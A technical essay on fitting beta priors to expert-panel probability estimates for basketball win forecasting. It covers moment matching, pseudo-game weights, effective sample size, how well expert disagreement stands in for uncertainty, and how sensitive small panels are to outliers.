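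The full condition matters more when the variance doesn't come from a list of answers. *A new measure of treatment effect for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018), on combining clinical trial results, uses the same formulas in a program that searches for the best-fitting variance. It warns that the search may try very large variances and that α and β must stay positive. *Analytical probabilistic modeling of dose-volume histograms* (2020), on radiotherapy, gives the upper limit on the variance alongside the formulas.

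### Why not maximum likelihood?

The usual way to fit a distribution to data is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. For the beta distribution, as Vila, Saulo and colleagues (2025), in *A transformed-score approach to closed-form and one-step efficient estimation*, show, the best α and β satisfy

ψ(α) − ψ(α + β) = average of ln x

ψ(β) − ψ(α + β) = average of ln(1 − x)

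where x runs over the answers and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. No formula solves these equations for α and β, so a computer has to search for the solution. Moment matching takes one line of arithmetic.

A computer can do the search easily, and for the 14 invented answers it gives Beta(18.1, 6.6), almost the same as moment matching. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% is a bigger problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the equations can't be solved. Vila and colleagues also study formulas that avoid the search and come close to maximum likelihood, but these still take logarithms of the answers. Moment matching would still work if the expert who answered 90% had said 100%, and would give Beta(12.4, 4.4), though near-certain answers can distort the result.

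In *A hybrid parameter estimation algorithm for beta mixtures*, Schröder and Rahmann (2017) describe this problem in measurements of chemical marks on DNA, which are often exactly 0 or 1. A common fix is to replace each 0 with a tiny positive number. When they tried this on a made-up list of ten zeros and ten values from 0.01 to 0.10, the maximum likelihood estimates depended heavily on the number chosen, while their moment-based estimates barely changed and also worked with the zeros left in. Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently when they come from a beta distribution, but that is a weak reason to prefer it for 14 answers from people who tend to choose round numbers.

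### What the mean and variance leave out

Very different panels can have the same mean and variance. The prior would be almost exactly the Beta(18.3, 6.7) of the worked example if seven experts had answered 64.8% and seven had answered 81.5%, or if 13 had answered 75.5% and one had answered 43%. The fitted curve peaks at about 75%, which is a fair summary of the answers in the worked example but falls between the two groups of seven.

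In the cybersecurity workshop, the two discussion groups ended up far apart. Moment matching turns the five final answers for the hardest puzzle into Beta(3.5, 2.5), which has more than half its probability between 40% and 70%, in the gap between the groups.

Missing the two camps doesn't change the forecast before any games, which depends only on the mean, but it does change how the forecast responds to results. Suppose the forecaster in the seven-and-seven case believed that one camp was exactly right and that each was equally likely to be. After 17 wins in 20 games, the odds would be about seven to one in favour of the 81.5% camp, and the forecast would be 79.5%, compared with 78.4% from the beta prior. The gap is only about a point here, but it could be larger with camps further apart.

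Moment matching also does not account for the direction of skew in the answers. In the worked example, the highest answer is 17 points above the mean and the lowest is 13 points below it, so the longer tail is above the mean. But every beta distribution with a mean above 50% has its longer tail below the mean.

Penn notes that moment matching can't capture some asymmetric beliefs, and also offers a method that fits the curve to several points, such as the value that an expert thinks has a 25% chance of being too high. When each expert supplies a whole distribution, Penn measures how much the distributions overlap, and warns that combining distributions with little overlap may hide a disagreement that deserves to be reported separately. That measure needs more than one number from each expert, but if each gives only one, a list or simple plot of the answers would still show whether the panel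 is split into two camps.

Schröder and Rahmann handle separate groups by fitting a mixture, a weighted combination of several beta distributions. Their algorithm estimates how strongly each data point belongs to each group, matches moments within the groups, and repeats until the estimates settle. A mixture of two beta distributions has five parameters, two for each group and one for the groups' relative sizes, which is a lot to estimate from fourteen answers.

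## Reading the parameters as pseudo-wins and pseudo-losses

A Beta(19,7) prior works as if the leading team had already won 19 games and lost 7 from the same position. Maddox and colleagues credit this reading to Deshpande and Jensen, who called α and β pseudo-wins and pseudo-losses in 2016. The idea dates back at least to the 18th century, when Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance of another success after n successes in N trials as (n + 1)/(N + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

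Reading the parameters this way lets a forecaster judge a prior by comparing k, the number of imaginary games, with the number of real games. The comparison is fair only if imaginary and real games carry the same amount of information, and in these models they often don't.

### The 2016 scheme and its restatement

Deshpande and Jensen add ten pseudo-games to every state, a combination of one second and one lead. If the home team leads by more than 20 points, all ten are wins, and if it trails by more than 20, all ten are losses. Otherwise five are wins and five are losses. A window covers seven seconds and five leads, or 35 states, and so gets 350 pseudo-games.

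When the lead is 18 points or less, every state in the window has the even split, and the prior is Beta(175,175). At leads of 19 to 22, the window straddles the 20-point line, and the prior is Beta(210,140) at 19, Beta(245,105) at 20, Beta(280,70) at 21 and Beta(315,35) at 22. The prior's mean rises by ten percentage points for each extra point of lead, reaching 100% at a lead of 23.

In their college basketball paper, Maddox and colleagues restate the scheme as a single prior for the whole window, with Beta(5,5) for leads of up to 20 points either way and Beta(10,0) or Beta(0,10) beyond that. This version has 10 pseudo-games instead of 350, and its mean jumps from 50% to 100% between leads of 20 and 21. It can't be what Deshpande and Jensen calculated, because they report posterior standard deviations of at most 0.035, and a nearly empty window with a Beta(5,5) prior would have one of about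 0.15. With 350 pseudo-games, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.027.

Maddox and colleagues object that the prior for large leads is improper and may overwhelm the data. It is improper in both versions because one parameter is zero, which makes the area under the curve infinite. In practice, the forecast stays at exactly 100% until a team with such a lead loses. The second objection applies much more to the original scheme than to the restatement. If home teams with a 25-point lead had won 95 of 100 games, the restatement's ten pseudo-wins would raise the forecast from 95% to 95.5%, while the original's 350 would raise it to 98.9%.

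Their replacement for college basketball was a set of hand-picked priors, from Beta(1,1) to Beta(19,1), with at most 20 pseudo-games each. The panel they later polled for the NBA produced heavy priors again. The 21 fitted cells of the panel's grid have a median weight of 37 pseudo-games, and Beta(328,2) has 330, nearly as many as the 2016 scheme.

The home team that trailed by 18 points after five minutes shows what the weight does. After its single win, the three priors give very different forecasts:

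| Prior | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(6,54), from the NBA panel | 7/61 | 11.5% |
| Beta(5,5), the restatement | 6/11 | 54.5% |
| Beta(175,175), the 2016 scheme | 176/351 | 50.1% |

The single win comes from that one state alone. Deshpande and Jensen would have used the whole window, which covers deficits of 16 to 20 points and presumably contains more games, so their estimate was probably below 50%. But real results correct the heavier prior, Beta(175,175), slowly. If teams in this position win 10% of the time, the forecast should fall to 20% after about 30 games with Beta(5,5) and after about 1,050 with Beta(175,175).

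### What one pseudo-game is worth

A window also contains fewer real games than observations, because a game counts once for every second it spends there. After 423 seconds, Deshpande and Jensen have 53,165 observations in the five windows centred on leads of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. These windows cover every lead from −12 to 12 without overlapping. A game has one lead at each second, so it can be counted up to seven times across the five windows. The observations therefore represent about 7,600 games.

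A lead rarely changes much in seven seconds, so most of a game's entries fall in the same window. Once a forecaster knows that the home team won a game, repeating that result six more times adds no information.

Suppose each game appears c times, so that N observations come from N/c games. The variance of the observed rate is then c · p(1 − p)/N instead of p(1 − p)/N, and the prior's share of the forecast should be

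k/(k + N/c)

instead of k/(k + N). Take a 12-point lead after ten minutes, with its Beta(19,7) prior, and suppose that the window holds 700 observations from 100 games, of which the leading team won 80%. The usual formula gives the prior 3.6% of the weight and a forecast of 79.8%. If each game counts once, the prior gets 20.6% and the forecast is 78.6%.

The error is larger in rare states. If the game with the 18-point deficit stayed in its window for all seven seconds, the record would be seven wins in seven games, and the panel's prior would give 13/67, or 19.4%, instead of 11.5%. A forecaster can avoid this by weighting each observation by one divided by the number of times its game appears in the window.

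The 2016 scheme balances prior and data better because it repeats the pseudo-games as well as the real ones. Ten pseudo-games in each of 35 states are equivalent to 50 whole games, each lasting seven seconds. The prior and the data are inflated by a similar factor, so the forecast is about right and only the standard deviation is too small. A wider window adds pseudo-games as well as real ones, whereas a panel's prior has the same weight whatever the size of the window. In the NBA model of Maddox and colleagues, the window shrinks from 35 states to 21 with three minutes left and to seven in the last minute, so the same prior weight counts for more at the end of a game.

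Repeated observations from a game are more useful when they come from different states. In the invented football game of Brill and colleagues, each game supplies 56 plays with different scores, times and field positions but a single result. They measured the lost information by finding how many independent plays would give an equally accurate model. For 4,101 games, that number was 56% of the actual number of plays. It was 31% with half as many games and 84% with twice as many. Using every play was still much better than using one random play from each game. The 56% probably doesn't apply to a basketball window, where the repeated observations are nearly identical and a game that stays in the window for all seven seconds provides only one seventh as much information as its count implies.

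Brill and colleagues also showed how much false confidence the repeats can create. When they resampled single plays as if these were independent, their 90% intervals contained the true win probability only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to only 71%.

### Counting from α or from α − 1

The number of imaginary games also depends on which summary of the posterior a forecaster uses. The posterior mean adds α wins and β losses to the record. The posterior mode, the peak of the curve, is at

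(n + α − 1)/(N + α + β − 2)

when both posterior parameters are greater than 1, so it adds α − 1 wins and β − 1 losses. With the mean, Beta(19,7) counts as 19 wins and 7 losses, and the flat Beta(1,1) counts as two games. With the mode, Beta(19,7) counts as 18 wins and 6 losses, and Beta(1,1) counts as none.

The number of pseudo-wins and pseudo-losses depends on the starting prior. A forecaster who starts with a flat prior, Beta(1,1), and sees 18 wins and 6 losses ends up with Beta(19,7). To reach the same distribution by counting 19 wins and 7 losses, the forecaster would have to start from Beta(0,0), which is improper.

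The choice between the posterior mean and mode matters most when there are few games. After three wins in three games with a flat prior, the mean is 80% and the mode is 100%. The mean is the better forecast under the Brier score because it minimizes the expected value of (f − p)² over the posterior, where f is the forecast and p is the probability of winning.

### Effective sample size

Clinical trial statisticians face the same counting problem when they use earlier results to put fewer patients on placebo. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways to express a prior as a number of observations, called its effective sample size. The standard effective sample size for a beta prior is α + β.

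One justification compares two variances. The observed win rate over k games has variance p(1 − p)/k. Averaging this over the prior and setting it equal to the prior's own variance gives

k = (average of p(1 − p)) / s²

The average of p(1 − p) over a distribution with mean m and variance s² is m(1 − m) − s². Dividing by s² gives m(1 − m)/s² − 1, which is the moment-matching formula for k. So moment matching sets the prior weight k to the number of games whose observed win rate would vary as much as the experts' answers do.

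Priors that are not beta distributions have no α + β, and methods for measuring their effective sample size can disagree widely. For one heavy-tailed prior on a normal mean, a method based on variances gives 33 observations and a method based on the curvature of the prior at its mean gives 133. Neuenschwander and colleagues propose a test called predictive consistency. For a planned sample of N, the posterior's effective sample size, averaged over the data the prior predicts, must equal the prior's effective sample size plus N. A beta prior measured by α + β passes because N observations always raise α + β by N. The other two methods fail because, for a sample of 1,000, subtracting N from the expected posterior effective sample size leaves 67 and 70 instead of 33 and 133.

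Their own measure divides the curvature of the log prior at each value of the parameter by the information in one observation, then averages the ratio over the prior. It gives about 67 for the heavy-tailed prior at every sample size. They also apply it to a trial of a drug for a spinal disease, where eight earlier trials had included 513 placebo patients. Response rates in those trials ranged from 12% to 37%, so the 513 patients give much less information about the next trial than their number suggests. A mixture of two beta distributions, with α + β equal to 68 and 12, described the resulting prior well and had an effective sample size of 36. A forecaster who fits a mixture to a divided panel would need a similar calculation, because averaging α + β across the components gives the wrong answer, which would be 49 in this case.

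The measure jumps when a parameter equals 1, as it does in some panel priors. It equals α + β if both parameters exceed 1, but is 0 for Beta(1,1) and 1 if one parameter equals 1 and the other is larger. Apart from the flat priors, four cells in the NBA grid have β = 1. By this measure, Beta(167,1) counts as one game and Beta(167,1.1) as 168, although rounding alone could account for the difference between the two priors. Neuenschwander and colleagues note that the result is always α + β if the calculation uses the log-odds instead of the probability, so the flat prior counts as two games.

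### When the prior disagrees with the data

The sum α + β doesn't depend on the observed results, so it can't show whether the imaginary games are misleading. In *Being an informed Bayesian*, Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014) compare the posterior with one from a baseline prior that contains little information, and ask how many more observations the baseline would need to give the same average uncertainty. The answer can be negative. If it is −30 for a sample of 100, using the prior has the same effect as discarding 30 observations.

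A simpler version of the comparison uses the squared error of the forecast, the part of the Brier score that a forecaster can control. With N independent games, a true probability p and a prior with mean m and weight k, the average squared error of the posterior mean is

(k²(m − p)² + N · p(1 − p)) / (k + N)²

The average squared error of the observed rate alone is p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of games at which the observed rate would be as accurate. The table does this for 100 real games with an 18-point deficit, using two possible values of the true probability.

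| Prior | Worth of 100 games if p is 10% | Worth of 100 games if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(6,54) | 256 | 79 |
| Beta(5,5) | 44 | 77 |
| Beta(175,175) | 1 | 3 |

The panel's prior more than doubles the value of the data if the prior's mean is exactly right, but reduces that value by a fifth if the mean is ten points too low. With the 2016 prior, the 100 games have almost no value.

Comparing the two errors also gives a rule for when a prior helps on average:

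(m − p)² < p(1 − p) · (2/k + 1/N)

When N is large, Beta(19,7) improves a forecast if its mean is within about 12 points of a true probability near 75%. With a weight of 330 and a true probability of 98%, the prior mean must be within 1.1 points. Heavy priors therefore need to be far more accurate than light ones, though near certainty, exceeding the limit does little damage in absolute terms.

Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, reach a similar conclusion using hypothesis tests. They define a prior's effective sample size as the number of observations one would have to add to or remove from an ordinary test to change its test statistic as much as the prior does. In one simulation, the true probability was 70%, the sample size was 100, and the beta prior had a mean of 50% and a weight between 1 and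 20. The effective sample size rose to about 5 at a weight of 5, fell to zero at 10, and was −25 at 20. The measure of Reimherr and colleagues stayed positive up to a weight of 15 and was −6 at 20. The squared-error rule puts the break-even weight at 11.

The measures disagree even when the prior mean is correct. For a weight of 20, Wang and colleagues get 14 with their method and 31 with the method of Reimherr and colleagues. The exact figures are therefore not very reliable, but by all these methods, a wrong prior does more harm as its weight grows.

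A forecaster doesn't know p, but can check whether the results would be surprising if the prior were right. The R package described by Penn does this with a test proposed by the statistician George Box, which calculates the probability, under the prior, of a result at least as unlikely as the observed one. In Penn's example, 18 of 40 patients responded to a treatment, and the test gave 0.50, far above the warning threshold of 0.05.

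For the home team 18 points behind, Beta(6,54) gives a single win a probability of 10%, which is above the threshold. Two wins in two games would have a probability of 1.1% and trigger a warning. If the data count the one game seven times, the record becomes seven wins in seven games, which has a probability of about one in a million, so repeated counting can create a severe conflict from one unusual game.

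### Pseudo-games between teams

Forecasters can also use real results to choose the number of pseudo-games. Glickman (2026) does this in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* for models that rate teams or players from their results against each other. In the Bradley–Terry model, each competitor has a strength, and A's strength minus B's is the log-odds that A beats B. If A has won all five of their games and neither has played anyone else, the maximum likelihood estimate of this difference is infinite.

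Glickman's remedy is to add δ wins and δ losses to the record of every pair, where δ can be a fraction. For two players with one game between them, the winner's estimated chance in a rematch is

q = (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ)

which is also the posterior mean from a Beta(δ, δ) prior. An analyst can choose q and solve for δ = (1 − q)/(2q − 1). A q of 99% gives δ = 1/98, and a q of two thirds gives δ = 1, the flat prior. An alternative is to add a phantom player of fixed strength, against whom every competitor gets ρ wins and ρ losses. Both methods pull the competitors towards equal strength, whereas a panel's pseudo-games pull a forecast towards the experts' average.

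Glickman tested the methods on the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. He split the games into ten groups, predicted each group from the other nine, and chose the values that predicted best, δ = 1.26 and ρ = 40. With δ = 1.26, each team gets about 73 pseudo-games spread over its 29 opponents. With ρ = 40, it gets 80 against the phantom player. Each team plays 162 real games. The two methods produced nearly the same ratings. Without pseudo-games, Milwaukee, the top-rated team, had a 79.7% chance of beating Colorado, the lowest-rated. Adding the phantom player reduced this to 70.8%.

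A forecaster could tune the weight of a panel's priors in the same way, by multiplying every α and β by a common factor and choosing the factor that best predicts games left out of the fit. Each game would have to be left out whole, since otherwise its result could appear in both the fit and the test. Glickman warns that this kind of tuning can be unstable when data are sparse or one-sided, and suggests that expert judgement may then work better. Data on rare game states are both sparse and one-sided, so a factor chosen mainly from common states may not suit them.

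## Does disagreement among experts measure uncertainty?

The prior weight k depends on how much the experts' answers differ. Maddox and colleagues convert that spread into a number of imaginary games. This assumes that each answer is an expert's best single estimate, that the spread equals the uncertainty about the true probability, and that this uncertainty is equivalent to some number of games.

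The assumption about best estimates is the safest. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992, first published in 1987) tested it on American economic forecasters who gave both a single forecast and probabilities for a range of outcomes. On average, the single forecasts were almost the same as the means of the forecasters' distributions. Only about a quarter of regular respondents had gaps of more than a percentage point in at least a fifth of their forecasts.

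Some experts may report a summary other than the mean, such as the mode (the most likely value). Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, report that most forecasters for the European Central Bank (ECB) at first said their single forecasts were means, but that medians and modes later became more common. The difference hardly matters for a belief like Beta(19,7), which has a mean of 73% and a mode of 75%, but it matters more near certainty. Beta(10,1), for example, has a mean of 91% and a mode of 100%.

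Expressing the experts' uncertainty as a number of imaginary games risks double counting. The experts learned about basketball by watching it and probably saw many of the games in the data, so some of the imaginary games may be real games counted twice. For a rare state, an expert may even be remembering the only game in the data where it occurred.

The assumption about the spread is the most doubtful, and the value of k depends entirely on it.

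### Agreement without knowledge

Suppose someone bends a coin in an unknown way and asks 14 people how likely it is to land heads. They have no reason to favour either side, so they all say 50%. The variance of their answers is zero, so the formula for k divides by zero. If one person says 51% instead, k is about 35,000. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the forecast probability of heads on the next toss would still be 50.2%, whereas a flat prior would give 89%.

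The same people would also say 50% for an ordinary coin, and then a prior concentrated tightly around 50% would be reasonable. Moment matching gives the same prior in both cases because the answers are identical. The cases differ in how sure each person is, but nobody asked the panel about that.

In the basketball grid, tied games are the most likely to get identical answers, and Maddox and colleagues avoid the problem by giving them a flat prior. Experts also agree closely about extreme leads. Their estimates produce a Beta(328,2) prior for a team at least 15 points ahead with one to three minutes left. This agreement probably reflects real knowledge, since such teams almost always win, but 14 people who had never watched a game could produce the same prior by guessing 99% or 100%.

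Suppose the panel had 140 experts instead of 14. The sample variance estimates how much experts in general differ, so it would stay about the same, and so would k. In the worked example with 14 invented answers, the standard error of the panel's mean would fall from 2.3 to 0.7 percentage points, but the prior would carry about the same weight. This is sensible if all experts tend to make the same mistake, because polling more of them would not correct it, but it wastes information if they formed their views independently.

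Shared sources cause the opposite problem. Suppose all 14 experts consult one table that gives the leading team a 73% chance, and seven answer 72% and seven 74%. Moment matching gives k = 1,829. If the table summarized only 50 games, the prior would greatly exaggerate what the panel knows.

Similarly, five minutes of discussion in the cybersecurity workshop brought seven answers so close together that k would rise from 6 to about 500, although nobody had collected any new data.

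Zarnowitz and Lambros give several reasons why forecasts bunch together. Forecasters use much of the same public information and the same techniques, they see each other's forecasts in polls and the media, and many may not want to stand out. They may try harder to stay close to the others when they are very unsure, so agreement could increase when uncertainty does. But individual forecasters must have had some independent information, because averages of their forecasts were more accurate over time than most individuals' forecasts.

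### The missing part of the variance

Suppose that each expert gives a whole distribution for p instead of a single number. Expert i's distribution has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ. To combine the panel, pick an expert at random and draw a value of p from that expert's distribution. The average of p² for expert i is vᵢ + mᵢ², so the variance of the draw is

average of (vᵢ + mᵢ²) − m² = average of vᵢ + (average of mᵢ² − m²)

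The bracket on the right is the variance of the experts' means. This is the law of total variance:

total variance = average within-expert variance + between-expert variance

Clements and colleagues give the same formula for panels of economic forecasters and credit it to a 2005 paper by Wallis. Moment matching on single answers keeps only the between-expert variance, so it is correct only if every expert is completely certain of their answer. In the worked example, no more than three of the 14 experts gave the same answer, so if all were certain, at least 11 would be wrong.

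Including the within-expert variance solves the coin problem. If each person considers every value of p equally likely, each vᵢ is 1/12. The between-expert variance is zero, so the total is 1/12 and k = 0.25/(1/12) − 1 = 2, which gives the flat prior. Including this variance also solves the shared-table problem if the experts know the table covers only 50 games and report their uncertainty accordingly. Then k is about 49 instead of 1,829.

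### What economic forecasters' answers show

Researchers can measure how much the method leaves out by using surveys that ask forecasters for both a single number and a distribution. Zarnowitz and Lambros used a quarterly American survey about inflation and the growth of gross national product (GNP), the total value of output. Respondents gave single forecasts for the year and divided 100 chances among ranges such as 9.0–9.9%. The analysis covered 80 people who had answered at least 12 surveys between 1968 and 1981.

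The table compares the standard deviation of the single forecasts, which measures disagreement, with the average standard deviation of the forecasters' own distributions, which measures their uncertainty. All figures are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Time to end of target year | Disagreement | Individual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | About 1½ quarters | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Inflation | About 4½ quarters | 0.70 | 0.86 |
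| Inflation | All four horizons | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| GNP growth | About 1½ quarters | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| GNP growth | About 4½ quarters | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| GNP growth | All four horizons | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Disagreement was usually smaller than individual uncertainty, especially for short-range forecasts. Squaring the averages gives approximate variances, and disagreement makes up about 30% of the total variance for inflation and 40% for GNP growth. If disagreement made up the same share of the total variance for the 14 invented answers, k would fall from 25 to about 7 using the inflation share or 10 using the GNP share.

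The comparison with sport is imperfect because an economist's distribution describes the outcome itself, including chance events nobody can foresee. A basketball expert's distribution for p would include only uncertainty about p, so disagreement among experts could miss a smaller share of it.

A constant factor would correct k only if disagreement were always the same fraction of total uncertainty, and the data don't show such a stable relationship. When Zarnowitz and Lambros combined all four horizons, an extra point of disagreement went with only about 0.2 points of extra individual uncertainty. The correlation was 0.71 for GNP growth and 0.53 for inflation, but it was slightly negative for both at the shortest horizon. Correlations were above 0.8 when they compared individual uncertainty in this survey with disagreement in a different survey of economists, but that comparison used only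 13 years of data.

Later studies are mostly less favourable. Clements and colleagues, in their review, describe the evidence from the American survey as mixed. Giordani and Söderlind found a substantial link in 2003, but critics objected that they had fitted normal curves to answers covering only two ranges. Rich and Tracy found a very weak link in 2010. Studies of the Bank of England's and the ECB's surveys found little support for using disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty. Boero, Smith and Wallis found a strong correlation when they added the global financial crisis to their Bank of England data, but it came largely from the start of the crisis.

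*A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* compares individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement in the ECB survey and reports a relationship too weak to matter economically. Uncertainty depended largely on the forecaster, and disagreement on the survey date.

Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, applies the law of total variance to ECB survey data up to 2026 and finds that disagreement and individual uncertainty can move separately. As expected inflation fell further below the ECB's 2% target, forecasters disagreed more, but their individual uncertainty stayed the same. A measure based on disagreement alone would wrongly have shown growing uncertainty.

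### Three values of k from the same answers

The 14 invented answers have a mean of 0.731 and a variance of 0.00754. How much weight the prior should have, given these answers, depends on what the forecaster assumes about the experts.

Moment matching takes the spread as the whole uncertainty and gives k = 25. Suppose instead that each expert also has a standard deviation of ten percentage points around his or her own answer. This figure is an assumption, because nobody asked the real panel. The total variance is 0.00754 + 0.01 = 0.01754, and

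k = 0.1964/0.01754 − 1 = 10

A forecaster could also treat the experts like 14 thermometers in the same room. If each answer is the true probability plus an independent error, and the errors average out to zero, then s² describes the error of a single expert. The average of 14 answers has a variance of only s²/14, or 0.00054, and

k = 0.1964/0.00054 − 1 = 364

before rounding the variance. The table gives the resulting forecasts for a record with 85% wins.

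| Assumption | Standard deviation of prior (percentage points) | k | Forecast after 17 wins in 20 games | Forecast after 1,700 wins in 2,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread is all the uncertainty | 8.7 | 25 | 78.4% | 84.9% |
| Spread plus within-expert uncertainty | 13.2 | 10 | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| Independent errors around the truth | 2.3 | 364 | 73.8% | 83.2% |

The lowest and highest weights differ by a factor of more than 35, though the answers are the same. The thermometer assumption is the least plausible, because experts share information and so tend to make the same errors. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each expert's error has variance σ² and that any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The average of n answers then has an error variance of

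σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

A shared error moves all the answers together, so it adds nothing to their spread. The sample variance s² therefore estimates σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ². Substituting s²/(1 − ρ) for σ² gives

variance of the panel's mean = s² × (ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1/n)

For the 14 answers, this variance gives the following weights.

| Correlation between experts' errors, ρ | k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 364 |
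| 0.1 | 142 |
| 0.2 | 80 |
| 0.48 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 5 |

In this model, moment matching is exactly right when ρ is 13/27, or about 0.48. A correlation of that size is plausible, so k = 25 may be a reasonable compromise, but the method doesn't ensure this. The answers alone can't be used to estimate ρ, because a shared error doesn't change their spread.

Estimating the shared error requires cases where the truth is known. A sports panel has such cases because its experts also estimate win probabilities for common game states, which have thousands of results. If the panel's means typically differed from the observed win rates in those states by six percentage points, the forecaster could use 0.06² as the variance and get k = 54. However, experts may be less accurate about rare states than about common ones.

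### Treating the answers as evidence

Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) propose a fuller model of correlated experts in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*. They use Bayesian reconciliation, in which a decision maker starts with a prior for p, treats the experts' answers as data and updates on them with Bayes' rule. The result can serve as the prior for later data.

Wilson and colleagues combine it with the probabilistic Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. The exchange is supposed to bring the answers closer together, so moment matching would give the panel more weight after each round. The reconciliation model also uses the written reasons to group experts who think alike.

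The model has two levels. Each group has its own probability, p_g, and the answers of its members scatter around it. The groups' probabilities in turn scatter around p:

answer of an expert in group g ~ Beta(n_W · p_g, n_W · (1 − p_g))

p_g ~ Beta(n_B · p, n_B · (1 − p))

where ~ means "has the distribution". A large n_W means that members of a group give similar answers, and a large n_B means that the groups are close to each other. The decision maker gives n_W and n_B distributions of their own, so the answers can also change the estimates of how much experts differ.

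The variance of an answer around its group's probability is p_g(1 − p_g)/(n_W + 1). This is the moment-matching equation with n_W in place of k, but it describes how experts' answers scatter, not how uncertain the decision maker is about p. That uncertainty is calculated with Bayes' rule and depends on the number of experts and groups. Adding experts to a group reduces uncertainty about that group's probability, but p stays uncertain if there are only a few groups.

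Wilson and colleagues illustrate the model with ten synthetic probabilities that a pump fails in a flood, based on a real elicitation for a British project on climate resilience. Eight experts with similar reasoning gave answers from 33% to 49%, and two others gave 9% and 11%. The plain average is 35%, but the model's estimate is 30% because the eight similar experts count for less than eight independent ones. Moment matching would give Beta(3.7, 6.8), which keeps the plain average and has a weight of about ten.

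The estimate depends on the decision maker's assumptions. In the pump example, the starting guess for both n_W and n_B was about ten. With much lower values, the estimate stayed close to the decision maker's own prior mean, and with high values it depended almost entirely on the experts. Ten answers are too few to show which values are right, so reconciliation makes a hidden assumption about correlation explicit but doesn't remove it.

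Wilson and colleagues tested a related model for unknown quantities, in which each expert gives a median and a range. They used 45 studies from Delft University of Technology, in fields such as banking, volcanoes and dams. The studies included test questions with known answers, and they scored each distribution by the probability density it gave to the true value. The probability that the model's reconciled distributions scored better on average was 0.9999 against a randomly chosen expert, 0.9990 against an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions, and only 0.66 against a method that weights experts by their past accuracy. These results support the general approach, but they don't test the beta model for probabilities.

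One of the Delft studies shows why a forecaster needs both parts of the variance. Eleven experts answered 11 test questions about dams, and all of them gave ranges that were too narrow. The equally weighted average, which includes both the differences between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, scored better than any individual, and the reconciled distribution scored better than the average.

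Wilson and colleagues intend the single-probability model for one-off events. When an event can repeat under similar conditions, they suggest asking each expert for a range for the long-run proportion. Basketball leads are repeatable in this sense, so each panelist could estimate how many of 100 teams with a given lead would win and give a low and a high figure.

### In defence of the spread

The main argument for using only the spread is that it asks less of each expert. Collecting a low figure, a high figure and a best estimate for each of the 29 basketball cells would mean 87 numbers per expert. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) warns that long or complex questioning tires experts, and that a facilitator may first have to teach them the statistical ideas.

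The extra numbers may also be inaccurate. Falconer and colleagues cite a finding that experts' 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 65% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, they are then about 2.1 times as large as the experts think. But experts aren't always overconfident. Clements and colleagues describe research in which American forecasters were underconfident about inflation and growth up to a year ahead and overconfident about the following year.

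A cheaper option is to ask about confidence only once. Suppose the experts say that their knowledge of a typical cell is worth about c games. The average within-expert variance is then roughly m(1 − m)/(c + 1), and adding it to the spread gives

1/(new k + 1) ≈ 1/(k + 1) + 1/(c + 1)

With c = 50, the weight of Beta(19,7) falls from 26 to about 17, and that of Beta(328,2) falls from 330 to about 43. The new weight can't be much higher than c, however closely the experts agree. Using a single value of c is crude, since experts presumably know more about some cells than others, but it prevents a few nearly identical answers from producing a very heavy prior.

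Another argument is that the spread at least moves the weight in the right direction, because strong disagreement gives a light prior. In the cybersecurity workshop, experts split over the hardest puzzle, which gave a weight of only six, and a forecaster would want a light prior there. Agreement is a less reliable reason for a heavy prior, as the coin and the shared table show, so a low weight is more trustworthy than a high one.

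The data soon outweigh the prior in common cells. After 2,000 games, priors with weights of 10 and 25 give forecasts within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The weight also matters little after only one game, because all the forecasts stay near the panel's mean. It matters most in between. Forecasts with weights of 10 and 364 differ most at about 60 games, the square root of 10 × 364. If the leading team had won 85% of those games, the forecast would be 83% with a weight of 10 and 75% with a weight of 364.

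## Small panels, outliers and answers near 0 or 1

Even if the spread of the answers is the right measure of uncertainty, the prior weight k is unstable because it depends on the variance of 14 numbers, and one person can change that variance a great deal. The individual answers below are invented, because Maddox and colleagues published only the fitted priors.

### One unusual answer

The 14 answers in the worked example run from 60% to 90% and give k = 25. The table shows what happens if the expert who said 60% gives a lower figure and the other 13 answers stay the same.

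| That expert's answer | Panel mean | k | Forecast after 10 wins in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.1% | 25.1 | 62.9% |
| 50% | 72.4% | 18.4 | 60.8% |
| 30% | 71.0% | 9.3 | 56.7% |
| 10% | 69.6% | 5.0 | 53.9% |

Moving the answer from 60% to 30% lowers the mean by only two percentage points but cuts k by more than half. An answer that differs by d from the average of the others adds d²/n to the variance, where n is the number of experts. Here d is 0.44, so this answer adds 0.0139, about 70% of the new variance of 0.0200.

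The forecast falls by about six points, from 63% to 57%. The lower mean accounts for only about one point. The rest comes from the lighter prior, which gives the observed rate of 50% more weight.

The change can also push the forecast the wrong way. After 17 wins in 20 games, the forecast is 78.4% with the original answers and 80.6% with the 30% answer, even though one expert has become more pessimistic about the leading team.

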